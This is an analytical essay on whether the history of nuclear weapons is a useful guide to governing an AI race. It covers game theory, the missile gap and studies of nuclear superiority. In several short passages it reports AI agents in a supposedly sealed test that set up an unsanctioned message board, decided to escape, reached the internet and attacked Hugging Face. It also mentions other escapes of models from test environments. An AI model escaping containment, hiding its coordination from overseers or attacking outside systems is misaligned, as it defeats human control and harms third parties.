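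Tooze traces AI to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it from their own large cash reserves, but turned to Wall Street as the race to AGI grew more expensive. In his view, risky bonds and fragile financial engineering are now funding a technology that may threaten the world. He also thinks the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison for people to invoke when they talk about human extinction, because the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but the danger to civilisation came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

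Private contractors profited from the nuclear race too. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of this went to contractors, who did their best to keep Washington on alert so that the money would keep coming. But the government was essentially their only customer for nuclear weapons, and if it had stopped ordering missiles, they would have stopped building them. AI companies have investors who expect a return and millions of customers, so a government can still restrain them by law, but it cannot end the race just by cancelling its own orders.

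Commercial pressure also affects how closely people guard a technology. Gibbons borrows the term "surety" from a Pentagon handbook, which uses it to mean that nuclear weapons are "safe, secure, and under positive control". Soldiers guard the weapons, technical systems prevent unauthorised use, and a warhead can do its job without ever leaving its silo. AI companies, by contrast, depend on getting their products to as many people as possible, as quickly as possible, because a model that nobody uses earns nothing. Gibbons acknowledges that companies have sometimes held back, for example when Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos 5 model only to trusted users so that they could repair weaknesses in their computer systems.

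AI can also be hard to guard before anyone releases it. In her War on the Rocks article, Gibbons describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing them in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and decided that they needed to get out to finish their task. They then found a weakness that let them reach the internet. A warhead's guards have to worry about thieves, accidents and unauthorised orders, but they don't have to stop the warhead from escaping on its own. Gibbons concludes that surety is much harder to achieve for AI. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should still meet the same standard, which may mean delaying their release and strictly limiting AI systems' self-improvement.

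Her other comparison is about who makes the decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people through what users do with it. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, but AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful here because it shows how few checks there are on an AI executive.

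If private companies make the important decisions, a treaty between governments can achieve little until those governments can control their own companies. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, Christopher David LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

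### When second place is worthless

The critics discussed so far worry that AI is too widespread for nuclear-style control. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the precedent is misleading for another reason, which is that AI may leave the loser with nothing. Mutual vulnerability meant that neither superpower could win a nuclear war by starting it. The article argues that AGI would replace this stalemate with a race to get it first, because the winner would have it alone almost indefinitely, with fatal results for the loser. Each side would then be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop its rival from launching first.

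Deterrence is poorly suited to this danger because it works only against an act that the other side can punish. In the nuclear race that act was an attack, and building another warhead did not in itself kill anyone. With AI the dangerous act is switching on the system, after which the loser may be unable to punish anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues' "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is an attempt to solve this problem by making the threat apply before the system is switched on.

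The article calls the current situation a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more. A catastrophe would harm everyone, but only the winner would gain supremacy. A company would not normally sell a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but the article claims that a state might accept that risk if the alternative was certain defeat.

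Whether that is rational depends on what would happen if one side dropped out. Suppose two evenly matched countries are racing, and the chance of a catastrophe that destroys both is 50 per cent. If one drops out, the other carries on alone and the chance is still 45 per cent. A country that stays in therefore adds 5 percentage points to the danger and gets a 25 per cent chance of winning without a catastrophe. Staying in is the better choice unless the gap in value between losing and catastrophe is more than five times the gap between winning and losing.

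Now suppose that the remaining country, without a competitor, would take more care and reduce the risk to 10 per cent. Staying in would then add 40 percentage points to the risk, which would make sense only to a government that thought catastrophe was not much worse than losing. The suicide region therefore depends less on how dangerous the race is than on whether dropping out would make the world safer. The article's conclusion is strongest if a rival would be just as reckless without competition, which is far from obvious.

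A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* offers some historical support for fearing a sole winner. The United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war while it had a monopoly, and nobody dared to use the bomb once other countries had it. This is suggestive, but the monopoly lasted four years, and the United States used the bomb only in the first weeks of that period, at the end of a world war.

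### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken

The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, also thinks the familiar picture of the Cold War is too optimistic for AI. He explains why with two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects questioned separately would both do better if neither betrayed the other, but each has reason to betray. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash.

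Either game can describe two countries that must each choose whether to race or hold back. The table ranks the outcomes for one country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). It also includes the Stag Hunt, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think may describe the contest over AGI.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
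| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Kluth points out that players who meet repeatedly can avoid this outcome, which is how he explains the stability of Cold War deterrence. Suppose the numbers are amounts and not just rankings, and a country that cheats once gets no more cooperation. It receives 4 in the round when it cheats and 2 in every later round, while a country that keeps its word receives 3 each time. A country then does at least as well by keeping its word if, after every round, there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another. A race for a permanent prize removes this reason to cooperate,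 because a country that cheats and wins faces no further rounds.

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that the two worst outcomes are swapped, so racing together is worse than losing. If a country is sure that its rival will race, it should hold back and get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But if the rival will give way, racing is better. Each side therefore gains by seeming too stubborn or reckless to stop, and if both commit to racing, both get their worst outcome.

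Kluth takes the idea from Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would kill them both. But each can make an accidental fire more likely and hope that the other backs down, a tactic Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Kluth thinks AI makes this situation more dangerous because AI agents have already attacked other systems on their own.

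Kluth and the Lowy Institute are equally alarmed, but they describe different games. In the Lowy article, leaders would rather risk catastrophe than lose, which makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma however deadly the technology is. Kluth describes Chicken, in which leaders fear catastrophe more than defeat. The difference matters for policy because better evidence of the danger could persuade a government in Chicken to give way, but not one that still thought losing was worse.

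Kluth hopes that the United States and China can turn their contest into a Stag Hunt, where the stag they can catch only together is the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases. Nuclear technology offered mainly electricity, so the reward for cooperation may be larger this time. His doubt about all these games is that they assume human players, while AI systems may become players too and do not naturally share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Kluth still relies on the nuclear precedent, since Schelling devised his gasoline room for the Cold War, but he now draws on its crises rather than its long periods of stability.

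### A flattering version of nuclear history

A Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, objects that people who want to copy nuclear governance are copying something that worked less well than they think. Its admirers note that in 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and that there are still only nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors usually get the credit. The essay gives much of it to other causes:

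- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure, backed by security guarantees and the threat of losing military support.
- Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.
- Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending.

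Governments that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure to give it up, such as those of India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, succeeded in getting it. Even China and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, joined the treaty only in 1992.

The essay is just as sceptical of claims of credit for the absence of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. These near misses support Norris's view that luck played a part.

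This history weakens the case for an inspection agency more than the case for restraint in general. If American pressure and high costs did much to stop the spread of the bomb, governments could try to use both to limit the spread of AI. Pressure might work on countries that depend on the United States for advanced chips. High costs are less likely to work, because models nearly as good as the best keep getting cheaper.

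The essay also argues that governments are unlikely to find the political will for oversight. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world what atomic bombs do. The recent escapes of AI models from test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and most people never noticed them. According to the essay, such incidents alone are therefore unlikely to create lasting public pressure for oversight, yet the world cannot wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima.

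### Which differences change the lesson

A defender of the precedent can accept most of these differences. As Hatz argues, an analogy can supply concepts and warnings without a close likeness. Sometimes a different part of nuclear history also fits better. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter instead of to nuclear war itself. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. The paper warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of an attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Thinking of nuclear winter would presumably draw more attention to harm that spreads slowly and indirectly.

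Many of the differences weaken a nuclear lesson without overturning it. Chips are easier to replace than plutonium, so controls on them will leak more and stop working sooner. But nuclear controls leaked too, and few people conclude from Pakistan's bomb that those controls were pointless. Having more developers makes agreement harder. Private ownership adds a step, because governments must pass laws to restrain companies, whereas they could once give orders to their own laboratories. These differences are reasons to expect less from familiar measures, or to start on them earlier.

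Other differences would reverse lessons from the nuclear case. South Africa could dismantle its warheads, but nobody can recall an AI model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The nuclear powers could still limit their weapons after taking eighteen years to agree their first limits, whereas controls on a published model have to come before publication. The norm against using nuclear weapons does not carry over either, because people build AI in order to use it. A norm for AI would have to rule out particular uses, which would invite arguments about borderline cases.

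The largest reversal is in the effect of a rival catching up. In the nuclear race, this eventually made using the weapons less attractive, because the rival could retaliate. In a race for a prize that only one side can have, a close rival is a reason to launch before the system is safe. Applying the Cold War's lesson about balance to that kind of race would encourage the situation that makes it most dangerous. But if Horowitz and Kahn are right that the value of AI rises gradually, coming second is a much smaller loss, and two rivals can stay level without either having to take that risk. Horowitz and Kahn may be right about the models now on sale even if the Lowy Institute is right about a future system that could shut every competitor out.

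## What a technological lead was worth between nuclear rivals

A technological lead is worth racing for only if its holder can use it, and the nuclear race provides good evidence about whether it can. The United States was ahead of Germany without knowing it. It then had a nuclear monopoly for four years, followed by about two decades of superiority, meaning a larger or more capable force than a rival that also had nuclear weapons. At each stage, US officials misjudged how far ahead or behind they were.

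### The race against a German bomb

The fear that started the American project was reasonable. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that by the end of April 1939, Germany had held a secret meeting on fission and its war office had started a secret project. Many of the physicists who urged Washington to act had fled Hitler, and they knew how able their former colleagues were.

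But Germany never tried to build a bomb on the scale required. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. German scientists continued with a smaller project and made mistakes that nobody caught. Ord describes how they mismeasured graphite's properties and ruled it out for a reactor, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. They also arranged their uranium in layers, and tried the more efficient lattice only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

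The United States started its crash programme after Germany had decided against one, and it was the only country in the race to spend heavily. For the first three years, a poorly run committee with a small budget handled the American work. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

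Ord finds it puzzling that the Americans and British spied so little on a German programme they feared so much, especially as they took such trouble to sabotage its heavy water. A serious effort began only with the Allied invasions of Italy and France, when a mission called Alsos followed the troops in search of German scientists and their papers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read documents left by a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. British intelligence had leaned towards the same view for months. Groves wanted more proof, and the mission carried on into the spring of 1945.

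The discovery barely affected the Manhattan Project. Goudsmit recalls in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that when he said he was glad America would not need to use its own bomb, an officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it would use it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. By then most of the money had been spent, with 1944 alone accounting for 51 per cent of the total cost on Ord's figures. The war with Japan was another reason to finish.

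The Bulletin article argues that the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given what they knew, but that better intelligence might have made it unnecessary and freed vast resources for the war. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending, so the saving would have been smaller than the article suggests. Even a small chance that Hitler would have the world's only atomic bombs was worth insuring against at that price. The stronger criticism is that the Allies spent so little on finding out whether they had a rival. A few more agents in 1942 or 1943 would have cost almost nothing compared with the project's uranium enrichment factories at Oak Ridge.

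### Four years of monopoly

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to declassified Department of Energy figures. The historian David Rosenberg writes in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the military stored them unassembled, that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and that only about 30 bombers, all from a single base in New Mexico, could carry them.

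In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff appointed a committee to study how well an atomic air offensive would work. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. It expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Joint Chiefs wrote this assumption into their emergency war plan.

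Some people still wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, even at the risk of war, though he expected Moscow to give way. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if America were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could threaten anyone. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, said, according to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

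Gentile, writing on American air planning after 1945, describes the idea of preventive war as widespread. But striking first offended a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured it often spoke cryptically. Those who spoke plainly got into trouble. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Gresham, in a popular history, says that Generals Curtis LeMay and Thomas Power, who ran the bomber force in the 1950s, had also advocated first strikes.

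Matthews and Anderson spoke up a year after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) traces how American officials' worry that their advantage was running out affected their decisions between 1949 and 1954. Expecting to lose a lead soon can make war look more attractive than having the lead does.

NSC-68, the strategy paper that officials prepared for Truman in April 1950, considered and rejected a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union. It concluded that an attack would probably not force a surrender, that Soviet armies could still dominate most of Europe and Asia afterwards, and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. Truman told the public that September that the United States did not believe in preventive war. It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered, because nobody could show during the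 American nuclear monopoly that an attack would work.

While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union behaved much as it might have if nobody had. It rejected the American plan for international control. Czechoslovakia's communists took power in February 1948 with Soviet support. In June 1948, when the United States had about fifty bombs, Stalin blocked the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but these had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The United States and Britain then supplied more than two million people by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may help explain why Soviet fighters did not shoot down the transport planes, although Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

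Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, concludes that the American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he did not want to start a war. It also concludes that the monopoly made him less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look afraid. If that is right, the lead helped the United States deter attacks but made it harder to compel the Soviet Union to make concessions. People who want to win a technology race in order to dictate terms are counting on a lead to help them compel concessions.

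### How espionage and proof shortened the lead

In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks later. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test, but according to West Point's Modern War Institute, some senior officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw other evidence.

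Spies were one source of help for the Soviet programme. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the feasibility of a bomb, at about the same time as American scientists saw the report itself. In 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium. They had thought it needed enriched uranium because they had considered only a uniform mixture of fuel and moderator, the material that slows neutrons. They also learned for the first time that the reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed account of how to detonate a plutonium bomb. One Soviet participant estimated that the intelligence totalled 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord reports that most estimates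 of the time it saved fall between one and two years.

The other help was knowing that a bomb was possible, which was public knowledge after Hiroshima. Ord thinks this single fact was one of the most important secrets of all. Before 1945, a government had to commit money without knowing whether it would ever get a weapon, and cost estimates could be badly wrong. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times what the British report of 1941 had predicted. Ord compares the situation to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. After Hiroshima, Stalin could safely commit the money because he knew that a large enough programme would produce a bomb. Within two weeks of the bombing of Nagasaki, he had put his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of an enlarged programme.

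American measures to protect the lead sometimes gave the Soviet Union useful information. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known scientists' names had stopped appearing in journals. In August 1945 Groves published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to define what scientists could discuss. The first printing included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stop a reactor, and he had it removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the printings sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the subject was important. The Americans and British also bought up about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviet army found uranium in Germany that brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

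The extra year or two would have come at the end of the monopoly, when the American stockpile was growing fastest. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951. If the first Soviet test had come in 1951, the United States would have ended its monopoly with several times as many weapons as it had during most of the real one. The larger stockpile might not have changed what Truman did, since his objections were not only about numbers.

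The later races had even shorter lags. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a table of dates to see how long a leader in an important technology usually stays ahead. Ord takes the dates below from that table.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in years | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
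| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Counting the two-stage Soviet bomb of 1955 would make the fusion lag three years, and counting first flights would put the Soviet Union ahead in missiles. Britain's missile was the submarine-launched Polaris, which it bought from the United States. Bostrom's table also includes missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which the United States had in 1970 and the Soviet Union in 1975.

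Even so, the second country was never more than about five years behind in any of these technologies, while China got a fission bomb nineteen years after the United States. A country can therefore have a much shorter lead over its nearest rival than over everyone else. China then took three years to get from its first fission bomb to a fusion bomb, which had taken the United States seven. Late starters knew what could be done, so they avoided some of the uncertainty that had slowed the pioneers.

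### The missile gap

By the late 1950s both sides had hydrogen bombs, and many Americans thought their country had fallen behind in the means of delivering them. The Soviet Union had flown the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In November 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel of experts, gave President Eisenhower an alarming report on the Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

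American bombers stood at a limited number of bases, so the fear was that a few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy most of them on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. The danger therefore depended on how many missiles Moscow would have, and by when. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what different parts of the intelligence community had forecast in 1960.

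| Forecast made in 1960 | Soviet missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

These numbers were discredited in 1961. The official estimate that June was 50 to 100 launchers. According to a September memorandum in the US State Department's published records, opinions ranged from "a few" to 125, and the June figure was probably too high. The revised estimate of 21 September was 10 to 25. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear analyst at the RAND Corporation, remembered even fewer, four missiles at one site against about forty American ones, and the Bulletin article repeats his figure. Ellsberg's count may well be closer to what the Soviet Union could have fired, but it was not the published estimate. On either figure the United States was ahead, and it also had a far larger bomber force.

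A CIA (1975) essay on the affair attributes the dispute to an "information gap of major proportions", which photographs, intercepted communications and agents closed in late 1961. Before then, analysts had mostly inferred what Khrushchev would order from what Soviet factories could produce. But the first Soviet missile was cumbersome, and he chose to wait for a better one. Soviet launches did not go smoothly during the wait. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) counts 39 Soviet launching operations between January and mid-September 1961, with many more failures than in any earlier period.

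The forecasts also followed the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles the United States built in reply, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and came closest. A later estimate in US State Department records put Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, close to the Army and Navy's mid-1963 forecast of 200 and about a third of the Air Force's forecast for the same date. According to the Bulletin article, the Army and Navy's dissent was sidelined at the time.

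The false alarm cannot account for all of the American missile build-up. The United States went from a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1959 to more than a thousand by 1967. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence for most of those years, said in a speech in September 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. That is strong testimony, but Eisenhower had made the intercontinental missile a top priority in 1955, before the alarm, so the Bulletin article goes too far when it says that the sprint hastened the arrival of such missiles in general. Kennedy's administration also settled on about a thousand of the new Minuteman missiles after it knew that the gap did not exist. By then the armed services, Congress and the manufacturers all expected a large force, and McNamara was resisting Air Force requests for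 a much larger one.

In the mid-1950s, the United States had similarly overestimated the Soviet bomber force, crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers partly on the evidence of a 1955 air show. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the type that caused most of the alarm, while the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States knew it had the larger nuclear force. This was both a humiliation and a military problem for Khrushchev, who had been bluffing about Soviet strength. A year later he was putting medium-range missiles into Cuba, and most historians think one of his motives was to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that Soviet leaders did not expect to gain clear superiority but were far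 from willing to accept inferiority. It found no sign at the time that they were trying to match American numbers, but within a decade they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. One of the main effects of the American lead in 1961 was to give the Soviet Union a reason to eliminate it.

### What superiority meant once both sides could retaliate

A country has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. When both sides have one, they are mutually vulnerable, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in his 1979 article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* that it then no longer matters who has more weapons. He developed the argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989).

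Suppose one country has 5,000 warheads and its rival has 500, of which 100 would survive a surprise attack. Those 100 could destroy every large city in the first country. If the first country doubles its force to 10,000 and 90 of the rival's warheads would still survive, its advantage grows from 10:1 to 20:1, but its leaders are no more willing to start a war. Jervis thought that in a crisis between such countries, the side that cared more about the outcome and could better stand the risk would prevail.

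Some veterans of the Cuban missile crisis supported him. The United States had many times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union in October 1962, but in 1982 six of Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara, wrote in *Time* that the crisis had shown "not the significance but the insignificance of nuclear superiority". They had been unwilling to risk even a few Soviet bombs on American cities, and they thought that American conventional forces around Cuba had counted for more. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued during the crisis that the American strategic advantage was a reason not to be frightened. Both sides had a position to defend, since the six had spent twenty years arguing against larger arsenals and Taylor had wanted to bomb the missile sites.

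Governments spent heavily on nuclear superiority, which is hard to explain if superiority was meaningless. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, follows American nuclear policy from the "atomic blitz" plans of 1948 to the end of the Cold War and calls it a continuous search for superiority. Jervis argued that leaders clung to ways of thinking that nuclear weapons had made obsolete. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reject this explanation in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), arguing that mutual vulnerability was neither automatic nor permanent. Hidden forces may later become easy to find, so a government that stops competing could lose its ability to retaliate, while one that continues might escape its own vulnerability.

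There is good evidence that the American military tried to use technology to gain an advantage over Soviet nuclear forces. Austin Long and Brendan Green showed in 2015 that the United States worked hard to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War, and succeeded more than outsiders had supposed. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green argues that American officials in the 1970s saw an advantage in technology and competed hard in accuracy and submarine warfare while they negotiated limits on numbers. Soviet leaders were never sure that enough of their forces would survive an American attack.

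In the example above, the value of a lead depends on what happens to the 100 surviving warheads. Jervis is right that little changes while enough of them remain to destroy a country. Lieber, Press and Green are right that a great deal would change if only one or two remained, and that governments had reason to worry that this might happen. But a government can want an advantage and never get any use from it, and the United States also wanted to close a missile gap that did not exist. Records of what governments sought show what they believed about superiority, but not whether those beliefs were correct.

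### Counting crises and threats

Two statistical studies in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* examined whether a nuclear advantage benefited the state that held it, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the standoff between India and Pakistan that began in 2001. Some crises involved more than two of these states, so there were 26 pairs of opponents, or 52 observations with each state counted separately. Kroenig recorded whether each state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its basic goals. States with the larger arsenal achieved their goals a little more than half the time, and those with the smaller arsenal about one time in six. The relationship held after he accounted for conventional strength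 and whether a state had a second-strike capability.

Kroenig accepts that leaders in a crisis compete in taking risks, as Schelling described, but he thinks nuclear superiority affects how much risk they can stand. A country that expects to lose 20 million people in a nuclear war has more reason to hold out than one that expects to lose 100 million, even though either loss would be a catastrophe.

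In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied threats rather than crises, examining more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. A threat succeeded if the target gave in without a significant use of force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about a fifth of the time and other states about a third of the time. After adjusting for other differences, they concluded that nuclear weapons gave no advantage in making such demands. They think this is because a bomb cannot seize disputed territory, and because using one over anything less than survival would harm the user so much that the target does not believe the threat.

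| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | More than 200 military threats by any state |
| Comparison | Larger and smaller nuclear arsenals | States with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in to the demand |
| Success rates | Just over a half, against about a sixth | About a fifth, against about a third |

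Both results could be true, because the studies measure different things. In 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they stayed. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat that kind of outcome as a failed threat by a nuclear power. In Kroenig's framework, it can count as a success for the United States, which had more warheads and wanted to keep the status quo. A larger arsenal might help a country refuse demands without helping it get its own demands met, which would also fit the history of the monopoly.

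Neither study settles the matter. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, and each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. When one side clearly wins, the other almost never does, so the second observation adds little. In many of his cases, the United States also had advantages unrelated to warheads, and in so small a sample, statistical controls can only partly separate these advantages from the effect of warheads. His measure of success also obscures the winner's concessions. The United States got the missiles out of Cuba, but Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

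Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but their data may leave out the bomb's greatest successes, because a weak state that fears its neighbour's nuclear weapons may concede before anyone makes a threat. They tested for this selection and still found no advantage, though such tests depend on assumptions about the missing cases. Their comparison is also less relevant than Kroenig's to a race between two nuclear powers, since most of the threats they studied had nothing to do with such a race.

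Historians tend to distrust both exercises. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a tension between theorists, who want lessons that apply to the next case, and good historians, who embrace context and what does not generalise. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) finds that the leading histories, as well as the leading theories, have failed to explain important American choices about nuclear weapons. Present evidence does not prove either that nuclear superiority reliably won concessions or that it never affected anything.

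### Mistaken leads and real ones

Governments acted on the leads they believed existed. The United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not seriously trying to build one, and later built missiles and bombers to counter Soviet forces that mostly did not exist. When it did have a nuclear monopoly, it could not use it to make Stalin lift the Berlin blockade. The missile gap was the one large case in which Americans thought they were well behind but were actually ahead. That belief changed their budget, their presidential election and their war plans, while their actual lead went unused because nobody knew about it.

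Some of the mistakes understated the threat. The CIA expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the idea that Americans always exaggerated the threat (Wohlstetter, 1974). He recalled that influential early studies had assumed there would be no intercontinental missiles to defend against before the late 1960s and had treated the hydrogen bomb as having little or no strategic importance. He also showed that American forecasts in the 1960s repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, after the embarrassment of overestimating them before 1961.

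These errors did not cancel out, because both sped up the race. Overestimating the Soviets led the Americans to build at once, and underestimating them led the Americans to build as soon as they discovered the mistake. The Soviet test of 1949 shocked officials because they had expected more time, and within five months Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Sputnik had the same effect on American missile development in 1957.

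Secrecy made both errors more likely, and the country that was behind had the most reason to be secretive. Khrushchev hid his missile force because it was small. If American inspectors had been able to count it in 1959, they would have found almost nothing to fear, but they would also have learned that the Soviet Union could not yet protect itself against a first strike. He preferred to let the Americans believe he had hundreds of missiles, and they did for about four years. The United States built up its own forces in response, which left him further behind than when he started.

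## Whether a lead in AI would be worth more

Amodei thought that a lead in AI might last because AI, unlike the bomb, can help to build its successors. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. The full argument that such a lead could become decisive runs as follows:

1. AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The developer with the best systems improves them faster than its rivals improve theirs, so a small lead becomes a large one.
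3. Rivals cannot make up the difference by copying, stealing or spending.
4. The leader uses the gap to gain military or economic means that no rival can answer.

Each step depends on the ones before it. There is good evidence for the first and much less for the rest.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

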